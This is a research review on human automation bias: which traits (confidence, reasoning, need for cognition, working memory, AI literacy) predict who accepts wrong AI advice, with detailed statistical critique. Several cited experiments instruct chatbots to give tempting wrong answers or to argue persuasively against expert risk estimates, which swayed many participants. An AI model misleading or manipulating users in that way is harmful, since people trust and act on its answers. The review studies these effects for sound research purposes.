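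AI can influence people's self-confidence through more than its advice. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence that an AI expressed, although immediate feedback on their answers weakened the effect. According to an overview, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after they no longer had it. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) found that after people saw creative work, their confidence in doing the same task depended on whether they believed an AI or a person had made it.

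### Asking before the advice

An employer who wants to use confidence as a predictor should ask candidates how confident they are in each answer, on cases with known answers, before they see any advice. Even this may be too late for someone who has used the aid for months. *The Confidence Equation*, in the *Journal of Management Studies*, describes six studies of corporate credit rating in which people's first estimates moved closer to the AI's over three sessions. Their accuracy also improved, so they may have learned something useful from it. But a first answer that already reflects the aid's tendencies is not an independent check on it.

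The most useful score probably measures how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A tester can pair each right answer with each wrong one and calculate how often the right answer has the higher confidence rating, counting ties as half. In the earlier example, the well-calibrated reviewer would score 74% and the overconfident one 50%, the level expected by chance. Average confidence would be a poor substitute because it would favour the overconfident reviewer.

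Scores like these need plenty of cases. If a candidate gets 70% right on 30 cases, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so a tester couldn't distinguish mild overconfidence from bad luck. Short tests also inflate the expected calibration error, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it. With 30 answers spread evenly over five levels of confidence, even a perfectly calibrated person would typically score above 0.1. With 100 cases, the margin of error on accuracy falls to about nine points. A hospital that already has its candidates read 100 old scans without help would only need to ask how sure they were of each one.

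## Testing thinking style and reasoning ability

A reviewer who doubts an aid's answer still has to think the case through. People differ in how much they enjoy such thinking and how well they do it, and an employer could measure both in a few minutes. Reasoning ability has one of the largest reported links with following a chatbot's wrong answers, but much of that link may reflect skill at the puzzles in the experiment. Enjoyment of thinking has smaller and less consistent effects.

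### Willingness and ability

People high in need for cognition enjoy effortful thinking and tend to agree with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) used this statement as one of three items to measure need for cognition in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. The score reflects how much people like effortful thinking, which may differ from how good they are at it.

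Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, with little help from learned knowledge. A typical test item is to find the next number in the series 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, which is 18 because the gaps grow by one each time. These tests usually have a time limit.

A cognitive reflection problem has an obvious answer that is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used one about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The problem is to find the day on which the starter is half the size it will be on day 10. The obvious answer is day 5, but the correct answer is day 9, because the starter doubles between day 9 and day 10. Solving the problem takes both the willingness to doubt a first answer and the ability to find a better one, so a low score doesn't show which was missing.

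Willingness to think hard and ability to reason seem largely separate. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured need for cognition, fluid intelligence and two other traits in the same people. No correlation between any two of the four traits exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, so each pair shared less than 4% of its variance.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants typed answers to seven reflection problems, and most could consult a chatbot beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

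In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 could consult it. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 45.8% of the problems. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including problems on which they didn't consult it.

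The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Suppose that people who consulted it would have solved 46% of the problems without it, like everyone else, and that it had no effect on people who didn't consult it. The accuracy figures then imply that consulting the chatbot when it was wrong cut people's success rate from about 46% to 19%, a loss of nearly 60% of their right answers. On that estimate, the chatbot caused about 27 of the 80 percentage points, and most of the rest were mistakes people would have made without it.

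Shaw and Nave then looked at which people followed the wrong answers. For each standard deviation of extra trust in AI, the odds of following a wrong answer were 3.47 times as high. For each standard deviation of extra fluid intelligence, they were 0.23 times as high. The odds are the chance of following a wrong answer divided by the chance of not following it, so a person who follows 80% of wrong answers has odds of 4 to 1. One standard deviation more trust would change those odds to about 13.9 to 1, or 93%, and one standard deviation more fluid intelligence would change them to 0.92 to 1, or 48%.

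The same method gives approximate chances for someone one standard deviation above average on each trait:

| Trait | Consults the chatbot (average 54%) | Follows a wrong answer after consulting (average 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 65% | 93% |
| Need for cognition | 43% | 75% (not significant) |
| Fluid intelligence | 45% (not significant) | 48% |

These percentages probably exaggerate the differences between groups. Shaw and Nave's model gives each person and each problem a separate baseline, which makes its odds ratios larger than those calculated from raw percentages. In the model, the odds of a right answer were 5.2 times higher with an accurate chatbot than with none, but the raw percentages give a ratio of only 2.9. If the results for fluid intelligence shrink to a similar degree, a group one standard deviation above average would follow roughly 55% to 60% of wrong answers.

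That would still be a large difference for a two-minute test with 13 questions. But fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is what the task required. Someone who can work out the sourdough question will reject "day 5" whoever suggests it. The experiment can't show whether the same person would be better at rejecting a wrong mark on a mammogram, where reasoning from scratch helps less than knowing what tumours look like.

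Shaw and Nave's study also can't show whether cognitive reflection predicts automation bias, because it used reflection problems as the task and so had no separate reflection score for the people who worked with the chatbot. To test this, researchers would need to give people the problems first, without help, and then measure how they handled wrong advice on a different task.

### Time pressure and rewards

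In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chatbot on all but one problem, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. Trust in AI again predicted how often people followed the chatbot, but neither need for cognition (p = 0.16) nor fluid intelligence (p = 0.48) did.

The analyses of fluid intelligence in Study 1 and Study 2 measured different things, which may explain why their results appear to differ. Study 2 combined right and wrong advice. People who reason well should follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and these two tendencies could cancel out.

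In Study 3, some of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each right answer, along with entry into a $20 lottery, and were told after each problem whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for people without rewards or feedback. This 22-point difference is about what one standard deviation of fluid intelligence makes after allowing for the shrinkage described above. People with rewards and feedback also solved more problems without the chatbot (64% against 42%), so part of the improvement came from trying harder in general.

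Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave compared the first two outcomes and found that each additional standard deviation in need for cognition multiplied the odds of following the chatbot rather than correctly overruling it by 0.46. The same increase in fluid intelligence multiplied them by 0.37, and in trust by 4.36. Excluding failed attempts to overrule the chatbot, the average person followed about 79% of wrong answers. The odds ratios imply about 63% for someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition and 58% for someone one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence, though these figures too are probably exaggerated.

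Shaw and Nave describe people who follow the chatbot's wrong answer as showing "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. But their measure can't distinguish people who copied the answer from those who worked through the problem and made the same mistake.

The pooled data also show that these traits protect people only a little overall. The odds of solving a problem were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. That ratio falls to about 13 with one standard deviation more need for cognition, and to about 11 with one standard deviation more fluid intelligence.

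### Asking for advice and accepting it

A trait could affect whether people consult an aid or whether they accept its answer. In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less and solved more problems when it was wrong. Once people had consulted it, their need for cognition had no reliable effect on whether they followed its wrong answers (p = 0.41).

Taken at face value, the estimates in the table suggest that an average person would consult the chatbot and follow it on about 43% of the problems where it was wrong. For someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, the figure would be about 32%, mostly because they would consult it less often. But consulting it less often also means missing its right answers, so people who like to think for themselves aren't necessarily better at judging advice.

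The larger dataset suggests that need for cognition still matters once someone has asked, at least for finding the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. Study 1 does not rule this out, because it had only about two wrong answers per person at that stage. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.36 to 1.51, which includes the pooled estimate of 0.46. For someone one standard deviation above average, that interval corresponds to following between 59% and 86% of wrong answers.

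The people who ask are also a selected group. Someone who enjoys puzzles may consult the chatbot only when stuck, which is when they are least able to spot an error. Someone who dislikes them may consult it on all seven, including some they could have solved. Comparing the two only on the problems where they asked would make the first person look more susceptible than they are.

The evidence that need for cognition reduces chatbot use is also fairly weak. In Study 2, people who used the chatbot at least twice scored lower on the trait than those who used it once or never (3.36 against 3.57), and Shaw and Nave report a p-value below one in a billion. But their test had about 2,400 degrees of freedom, which should not exceed the number of people (485), so it evidently counted each person once for every problem. Counting each person only once would give a p-value of roughly 0.01 to 0.02, and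 another analysis of the same question in the same experiment gave 0.10.

People often ask for help with tasks that need little thought. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) offered people a chatbot for short tasks such as adding 27 and 56. On the easier tasks, people chose the chatbot 38% of the time, while a separate group asked how they would prefer to do the tasks chose it 20% of the time. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for need for cognition and other traits. Using the chatbot for easy tasks took about ten seconds longer than doing them alone.

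Yu and colleagues also report that need for cognition "positively predicts" how much time people expect AI to save. Taken literally, this means people who enjoy thinking expect larger savings, but the researchers conclude that people less willing to think are the ones who overestimate them. Unless a higher score means less enjoyment of thinking, one of these statements must be wrong, so the result is not much use for predicting who will ask AI for help.

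In many jobs, people don't choose whether to get automated advice. For example, a radiologist may use software that marks every scan. An office worker with an optional chatbot can choose whether to consult it, so an employer might care about both that decision and whether the worker follows the advice.

### Need for cognition in other experiments

Jones and colleagues did not let students choose whether to ask an AI model. The students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with the model. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, and on the last question it always argued against the student's answer. In one experiment, about half the students saw only a one-line hint.

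Across the first three experiments, which had 671 students, those who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. This result narrowly missed significance after correction for testing ten subscales (p = 0.054). The association between need for cognition and how far students' confidence moved towards the model's answer remained significant after the same correction (p = 0.009). Students' ratings of their own expertise did not predict resistance.

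This is good evidence that need for cognition can affect acceptance when everyone receives the advice, but the effect is small. The analysis also combined true and false arguments, so it doesn't show that people high in need for cognition are better at telling true arguments from false ones. The students filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, and giving way five times might have made them less inclined to describe themselves as keen thinkers.

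Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, measured need for cognition beforehand and analyzed responses to good and bad advice separately. Fifty students solved 14 Python programming problems with an AI assistant whose suggestions were wrong on six. Need for cognition correlated at 0.37 with the share of suggestions that students handled correctly, explaining about 14% of the variance. It correlated at −0.31 with rejecting good suggestions but did not correlate significantly with accepting bad ones.

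The students who enjoyed thinking thus did better mainly because they recognised good advice, which isn't the same as resisting automation bias. In addition, the questionnaire was specifically about enjoying programming problems, so the students who scored high may have known more about programming. Students' self-rated programming knowledge had almost the same correlation with handling suggestions correctly (also 0.37).

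The same experiment casts some doubt on the large effect of trust that Shaw and Nave found. General trust in AI, measured before the task, did not significantly predict accepting bad suggestions, but trust in the assistant, measured afterward, correlated with accepting them at 0.44. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some of their participants may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

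Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make financial decisions with AI advice and also measured need for cognition, but their paper gives no result for it. All the advice in their experiment was sound, so it couldn't have shown who accepts bad advice. Participants who found it more demanding to assess the AI's recommendations accepted fewer of them, even though all were sound. Researchers often measure need for cognition as a side question, and if they are more likely to report it when it predicts something, the published results will make it look like a better predictor than it is.

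### When people have to stop and think

Need for cognition may matter more when the aid's design gives people a reason to think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

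The designs most helped people with a high need for cognition. This makes sense if a pause only gives people the chance to think, because someone who dislikes thinking may just wait for it to end. Such a pause could therefore reduce errors overall and still widen the gap between reviewers who like thinking and those who don't. It would be unwise to rely on it to make up for choosing reviewers who don't want to check.

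In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, usually without being aware of it. In their experiments with mazes, overreliance changed with the difficulty of the task, the effort needed to follow an explanation and the money at stake.

In simplified form, a person checks when

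e × s × B > C

where e is how likely they think the advice is to be wrong, s is their chance of spotting the error if they check, B is the benefit of catching it, and C is how costly the effort feels. Trust in AI lowers e, reasoning ability raises s, and need for cognition lowers C.

Suppose a reviewer thinks that 10% of the advice is wrong, would spot half of the errors by checking, and would save 20 minutes of later work by catching one. Checking would then save one minute on average. A reviewer who finds that checking feels like two minutes of effort will skip it, while one who enjoys it, and finds that it feels like half a minute, will check. If catching an error saved two hours, checking would save six minutes on average and both would do it. If it saved only two minutes, neither would. Need for cognition would predict which reviewer checks only in the 20-minute case, which may be one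 reason it predicts behaviour in some experiments and not in others.

### Leaving decisions to others

Psychologists also classify people by how they usually make decisions. Vigilant people gather information thoroughly before deciding, hypervigilant people decide in an anxious rush, and "buck-passers" leave decisions to others. Buck-passing seems especially relevant to automation bias because people can always hand the decision to an AI system.

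In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 people to tell facts about food from myths, with suggestions available from an AI. People more inclined to leave decisions to others ("buck-passing") sought the AI's suggestions more, relied on them more and spent less time reading its explanations, while more vigilant people spent longer reading them.

The difference in reading time is evidence about checking itself, but people can read an explanation carefully and still believe it, especially if they have no other source of information about the food. People who rely more on suggestions in general also don't necessarily accept a larger share of the wrong ones. A seeded-error test that recorded reading times could show whether vigilant people catch more errors.

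Shaw and Nave measured a related trait, the need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for definite answers and a dislike of uncertainty. In Study 1, the odds of following the chatbot after consulting it roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in this trait (p = 0.036). Because they tested four traits against several outcomes, a result of that strength could easily be due to chance.

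### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different outcomes as the same. People with a higher need for cognition asked for advice less often in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accepted slightly less advice of all kinds in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and used good advice better in Pitts and colleagues'. These findings are compatible, but none shows that people who enjoy thinking accept much less wrong advice when it appears automatically, which is what a hospital or an agency would usually want to know.

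Short questionnaires lower correlations less than one might expect. Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition with five items, while a common longer version has 18. If the longer version has a reliability of 0.90, five typical items from it would have a reliability of about 0.71, and using them instead would lower an observed correlation by only about 11%.

Using too few wrong recommendations weakens the measured correlation more. By the formula used earlier for seeded errors, a score based on two wrong recommendations would have a reliability of about 0.28, which would cut a correlation nearly in half. Pitts and colleagues used six. If the true correlation between need for cognition and accepting wrong advice were −0.3, noise in a five-item questionnaire and a six-error test would weaken the measured correlation to about −0.19. An experiment with 50 people would detect a correlation of that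 size only about a quarter of the time, so the null results from Pitts and colleagues and from Swaroop and colleagues don't rule out a modest effect.

The largest result for reasoning ability comes from a task that was itself a reasoning test, so reasoning ability needs a different kind of test. The most useful experiment would first measure people's fluid intelligence and cognitive reflection, then count how often each person abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice in realistic work.

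Until someone runs that experiment, an employer who wants to test reasoning should use problems from the job. Reflection puzzles have circulated so widely that a good score may only mean the candidate has seen them before. A candidate who takes the test at home can also ask a chatbot for the answers.

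## Testing working memory and attention

Even a reviewer who reasons well needs spare attention to check an aid. The complacency questionnaire in the NASA experiment may have predicted missed failures only because it identified inattentive people. Psychologists can test attention and working memory directly. These tests predict fairly well how people perform with automation in general, but evidence on whether they predict who will accept wrong advice is mixed.

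### What the tests measure

A complex-span task measures working memory capacity by having people remember things while they do something else. In operation span, a person alternates between solving a simple sum and seeing a letter, then recalls the letters in order. The sums stop people from silently repeating the letters. Leidheiser (2016), in *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency*, used sets of three to seven letters and added up the lengths of the sets that each person recalled perfectly, with no credit for partly recalled sets. Someone who recalled three five-letter sets and no others would score 15 out of 75.

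The score depends on attention as well as memory because the person has to switch between sums and letters without losing track. Lee and Engle (2026) argue in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* that complex-span scores predict so many abilities mainly because they reflect attentional control, the ability to stay focused on a goal and ignore distractions.

Other tasks measure attentional control with little demand on memory. In the antisaccade task, something flashes on one side of the screen, and the person must look the other way to catch a target before it disappears. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, and the usual score is how much the mismatch slows them down. That score is a difference between two reaction times, so it contains the noise from both. Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022) report in *The role of attention control in complex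 real-world tasks* that Stroop scores and those from a similar task typically correlate at only 0.10 to 0.20. The antisaccade task and a task of remembering only the shapes of one colour are both scored by counting right answers, and those scores correlated at 0.45 in a study of 396 people.

Some psychologists doubt that attentional control is a single ability. Researchers have had trouble establishing it as one, and Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) concluded that noisy measurement doesn't explain why. Myers discusses their work in *How attentional control got too much attention*.

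Many automation researchers use a questionnaire instead, usually the Attentional Control Scale, in which people rate how well they focus and shift their attention. Questionnaire and task scores often correlate only weakly, as Dang, King and Inzlicht discuss in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (2020). A task measures a person's best effort over a few minutes, whereas people answer a questionnaire based on what they think they are usually like. People also have little idea how well others concentrate, so they may not know how their own attention compares. A finding about people who say they concentrate well may therefore not hold for people who do well on the antisaccade task.

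### How limited attention could lead to errors

Checking an aid competes with a person's other tasks, so people with less capacity might cope by checking less often. In eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues reviewed, operators who missed an automated system's errors had looked at its display less, which supports part of this account. But moving the display to the centre of the screen didn't solve the problem, so people can apparently have the information in front of them and still attend to something else.

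Capacity could also matter after the aid fails. Textor (2020), in *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults’ Performance*, describes how an operator who has left a task to a machine falls "out of the loop" and has to take back all the mental work at once when the machine fails. The more of the task the machine was doing, the more the operator has to take back. Someone whose dictation software fails only has to start typing, but a driver whose lane-keeping system fails has to work out the car's speed, its position and nearby hazards.

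The third possibility is that people who forget an aid's past mistakes trust it too much, because they need to remember those mistakes to learn how accurate it is.

These accounts assume that people with good attentional control will use some of it on the aid, but they may not. Lee and Engle describe experiments in which people listened to one stream of speech and ignored another. People with high working memory capacity were less likely to notice their own name in the ignored stream, but more likely to notice it when the task was to monitor both streams. By analogy, a reviewer with excellent control who sees the manual work as the real job might be very good at ignoring the aid.

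People also don't seem to direct their attention to the aids that need it most. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% accurate. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the three, and their ability to detect failures hardly varied with the display's accuracy. They detected fewer failures when the workload was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Misses should be a harder test of attention because, unlike false alarms, they don't prompt the person to check anything.

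### Performing well and resisting wrong advice

Greater capacity could improve a person's results without making them any harder to mislead. Suppose an aid is right in 80% of cases, and a person with low capacity gets 70% of cases right when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong. A person with more capacity could do better in several ways:

| Effect of greater capacity | Correct when the aid is right | Correct when the aid is wrong | Correct overall |
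|---|---|---|---|
| None (the low-capacity person) | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Helps with every case | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| Helps only with using right advice | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| Helps only with resisting wrong advice | 70% | 55% | 67% |

The gap between the two kinds of case shrinks only in the last row. A study that measured only overall accuracy would show that capacity helps in all three, but least where capacity protects people from wrong advice.

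There is good evidence that capacity predicts overall performance. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies for the US Air Force. It found that performance with automation correlated at 0.43 with working memory and at 0.33 with self-rated attentional control, explaining about 18% and 11% of the variance. Most correlations for attitude questionnaires are smaller.

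Spatial ability had an even stronger correlation, at 0.52, probably because many of the experiments involved maps, drones or robots. Some of these correlations may therefore reflect aptitude for the simulated job more than skill at supervising a machine.

Brady and colleagues also looked at monitoring tasks such as vigilance tests, in which people watch for rare signals over a long period. Performance on monitoring tasks correlated at 0.31 with working memory and at 0.28 with self-rated attentional control. Vigilance seems especially relevant to a reviewer whose aid seldom fails, but people taking a vigilance test know that their whole job is to spot the signal, whereas a reviewer has an aid that already seems to be doing that job. Brady and colleagues couldn't estimate a correlation with complacency itself because too few studies had measured it in comparable ways.

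#### Three experiments on working memory

The best evidence that working memory capacity protects people from wrong advice comes from Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin's *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016). They varied how much of the task the automation did and whether it was right. The more of the task it did, the more it helped people when it was right and the more it harmed them when it was wrong. The harm was greatest for people with lower working memory, who also trusted the automation more.

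Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues (2016) found a different pattern in older adults, reported in *The effect of individual differences in working memory in older adults*. Participants with higher working memory performed better when the automation was right, but everyone performed poorly when it was wrong, regardless of working memory. Greater capacity therefore went with a larger gap in performance between right and wrong advice, as in the third row of the table.

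Leidheiser tested 40 students and 42 adults aged 65 to 75. On each of 160 trials, they had to find the closest pair of friendly and enemy units on a map while also watching for a radio call sign. A table beside the map gave distances between units, but these were wrong on one trial in five. In half of the trials the table listed all nine possible pairs ("information automation"), and in the other half it ranked the best three ("decision automation").

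Among the older adults, working memory explained 18% of the variance in overall accuracy with information automation and 11% with decision automation. It didn't significantly predict the students' accuracy, although their working memory scores varied almost as much.

With decision automation, participants chose the right pair on about 76% of trials when the table was right and 44% when it was wrong. Judging from Leidheiser's statistics, this gap had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points between people. Chance alone would have produced only about 11 points, given 16 trials with a wrong table and 64 with a right one. People therefore seem to have differed widely in how much the table's errors affected them, at least within one session.

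Working memory explained little of those differences, accounting for only 1.3% of the variance in Leidheiser's complacency score after adjusting for age. Unexpectedly, people with higher capacity tended to be slightly more complacent. The estimated effect was 0.13 on a scale similar to a correlation, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.38, which makes a strong protective effect unlikely.

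The complacency score gave equal weight to the gaps in accuracy and response time, although on average people took about as long whether the table was right or wrong. If the response-time half was pure noise, the interval for accuracy alone would be wider, at about −0.17 to 0.54. Nobody did the task without a table, so a large gap could mean that wrong distances hurt a person's performance a lot or that right ones helped it a lot.

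These experiments are better evidence that working memory capacity predicts performance than that it predicts resistance to wrong advice. They are also not fully independent, since Richard Pak worked on the first two and supervised the third. Their results could be reconciled if working memory protects younger people when a machine does most of the task, but Leidheiser's results for decision automation give little support to that idea. Textor's experiment also fits the theory poorly, because wrong automation did extra harm only when the workload was low, whereas a shortage of attention should do the most harm when people are busy.

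### False alarms, misses and trust

Attentional control may affect which of an aid's errors mislead a person. Chen and Terrence (2009), in *Effects of imperfect automation and individual differences on concurrent performance*, had people act as both gunner and robot operator in a simulated military vehicle. An aid pointed out targets for the gunner, and its mistakes were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. An aid prone to false alarms did more harm to people who rated their own attentional control as high, while one prone to misses did more harm to people who rated it as low.

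A plausible explanation is that people with low self-rated control relied on the aid's alerts to know when to look, so they made omission errors when it gave none. People with high self-rated control may have stopped heeding the aid because it often raised false alarms, and so ignored some correct alerts too. If so, choosing reviewers with high scores could replace some overreliance with underreliance. The scores came from a questionnaire, so the same pattern might not appear if control were measured with a task such as the antisaccade.

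The evidence on trust is no clearer. Rovira and colleagues found more trust among people with lower working memory. Ku (2024), in *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory*, found that before an automated aid had failed, people with better attentional control trusted it more. These results appear to conflict, since working memory tests partly measure attentional control. Ku also found that fluid intelligence, but not working memory, predicted how far people's trust recovered after the failures.

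### A gene linked to resisting wrong advice

Working memory depends partly on dopamine in the front of the brain, so some researchers have looked for a genetic marker of automation bias. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias in Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) studied the DBH gene, which carries the instructions for an enzyme that turns dopamine into noradrenaline, another chemical messenger. They used two variants of the gene to divide 100 people into groups with low and high enzyme activity, then gave both groups a simulated military command task with an imperfect aid.

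When the aid was wrong, the low-activity group made faster and more accurate decisions. They also verified the aid's recommendations more often, which suggests that their advantage came from more checking and not just from being better at the task.

Even so, the result deserves little weight. Many links between single genes and behaviour have disappeared when researchers tested them in larger samples, and this one seems to have no published replication. Common gene variants usually have tiny effects on complex behaviour. If a variant explained 0.5% of the variance between people, an experiment with 100 people would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it. A statistically significant result would also overestimate the effect, because a correlation in a sample of that size must explain nearly 4% of the variance to be significant.

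Employers in the United States couldn't use such a test anyway, because federal law forbids them to base hiring decisions on genetic information.

### Using the tests to choose reviewers

An employer can reasonably test reviewers' working memory if they must handle several demanding tasks at once, because it predicts how well people do such work. But a high score is not a sign that someone will catch the aid's errors. Such a test would also have favoured the students in Leidheiser's experiment, who averaged 38 points out of 75, compared with 23 for the older adults.

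A test in which the aid is set up to make errors would measure candidates' attention to the aid more directly, provided that they have other work to do at the same time and some of the errors are failures to flag a problem.

The simulations described here used tables, alarms and marked targets, so they provide little evidence about chatbots. Checking a long written answer against several documents may strain working memory much more than checking a table of distances. Researchers could test this by giving people the same wrong claim in a short answer and a long one, and seeing whether working memory predicts who catches it when the answer is long but not when it is short.

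## Judging by AI literacy and past use of AI

Research conflicts on whether AI literacy makes people harder to mislead with AI, partly because researchers use the term for several different things and partly because few of them have measured whether people accept wrong advice. Employers may expect it to help. Someone who knows that chatbots invent references, for instance, has a reason to look one up.

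### Knowledge, use and training

Self-rated literacy is how much people think they know about AI. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to rate their familiarity with seven terms, including "hallucination", "token" and "prompt", from 1 (none) to 5 (full).

Tested knowledge is how many questions about AI a person answers correctly. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used a 25-question multiple-choice test on where AI is used, how it works, how to use it well and what the rules require. Some of its studies used a 17-question test instead.

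Frequency of use is simpler to measure. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people how often they used generative AI, with answers ranging from more than once a day to less than once a month. Formal training is simpler still, because a person has either taken a course or not. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training.

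People who score high on one of these measures may score low on another. About 80% of Yazan and colleagues' participants used a chatbot at least weekly, but their average familiarity with the seven terms was only 2.26 out of 5. Tully and colleagues gave 401 online workers the 17-question test and asked how often they had used AI writing assistants, image generators and similar tools in the past six months. Those who knew more about AI tended to report using it less (a correlation of about −0.28). Employers therefore can't assume that heavy users of AI know how it works.

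### Tested knowledge and willingness to use AI

Most people in each of four groups polled by Tully and colleagues expected the opposite, with between 64% and 74% predicting that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

In one of the studies, 234 students took the 25-question test and then rated how far they would use a text generator for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work as written). Each extra right answer went with a rating 0.05 points lower, so two students one standard deviation apart in knowledge would differ by about 0.18 points. The correlation was about −0.23, meaning that test scores explained 5% of the variance in ratings. In the other studies of individuals that used a single overall measure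 of receptivity, the variance explained ranged from about 0.5% to 10%.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical, and that this awe makes them keener to use it. This seems to apply mainly to tasks that appear to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour. In a study of 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to give it such tasks, but those who knew more were more willing to give it tasks that seemed to need only qualities machines also have, such as logic. Much of the work that human reviewers oversee, such as matching faces or sorting scans, probably looks more like the second kind of task.

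Wanting to use AI is also different from accepting its mistakes. In another of Tully and colleagues' studies, people who knew less about AI were more interested in AI products, even though they thought AI was less capable and feared it more. Someone who finds a chatbot marvellous but doubts its accuracy might use it often and check its answers carefully, while a more knowledgeable person might use it rarely, for tasks they think it does well, and not check its answers. The results therefore help predict who will choose to use AI, but not who will catch its errors.

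### A little knowledge

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how people use advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each military aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. They then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn combined three measures into an index of AI background from 0 to 1. Familiarity with AI counted for 40%, experience with coding and AI applications for another 40%, and a two-question knowledge quiz for 20%. They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to trust it more appropriately. This pattern would resemble the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate how much they know.

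The results roughly matched that pattern. According to the study's statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

These percentages look low because they include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Each question had two possible answers and the AI's advice was randomly correct half the time, so it would have contradicted participants in about half of all rounds, however skilled they were. If participants switched only when contradicted, they changed their answers in about 40%, 50% and 32% of disagreements.

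The fall at the top of the curve is less certain than the rise. The 16% figure is the model's prediction for an index of 1, but the highest actual score was 0.86, where the predicted rate is between 19% and 20%, about the same as for people with no background. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 out of 9,016 got full marks on both quiz questions. The average index was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The predicted rate of switching rises by about three percentage points from one standard deviation below that average to one above it, so for most people, knowing more about AI went with following it slightly more often.

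The main measure also combines switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. Horowitz and Kahn separated the two in a further analysis. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with a lot. This is their most encouraging result, because it suggests that some people with more AI background can tell good advice from bad. But it again depends on the small number of people with high scores, who may also have differed in other ways, since experience with programming counted towards the index.

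### People who think they know about AI

Yazan and colleagues found that people with higher self-rated literacy relied more on an AI. Their participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and an expert recommendation to set aside money for the project's risks. After deciding whether to approve this budget, participants talked to an AI assistant instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of the 291 people who had approved the budget, 57% then rejected it. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

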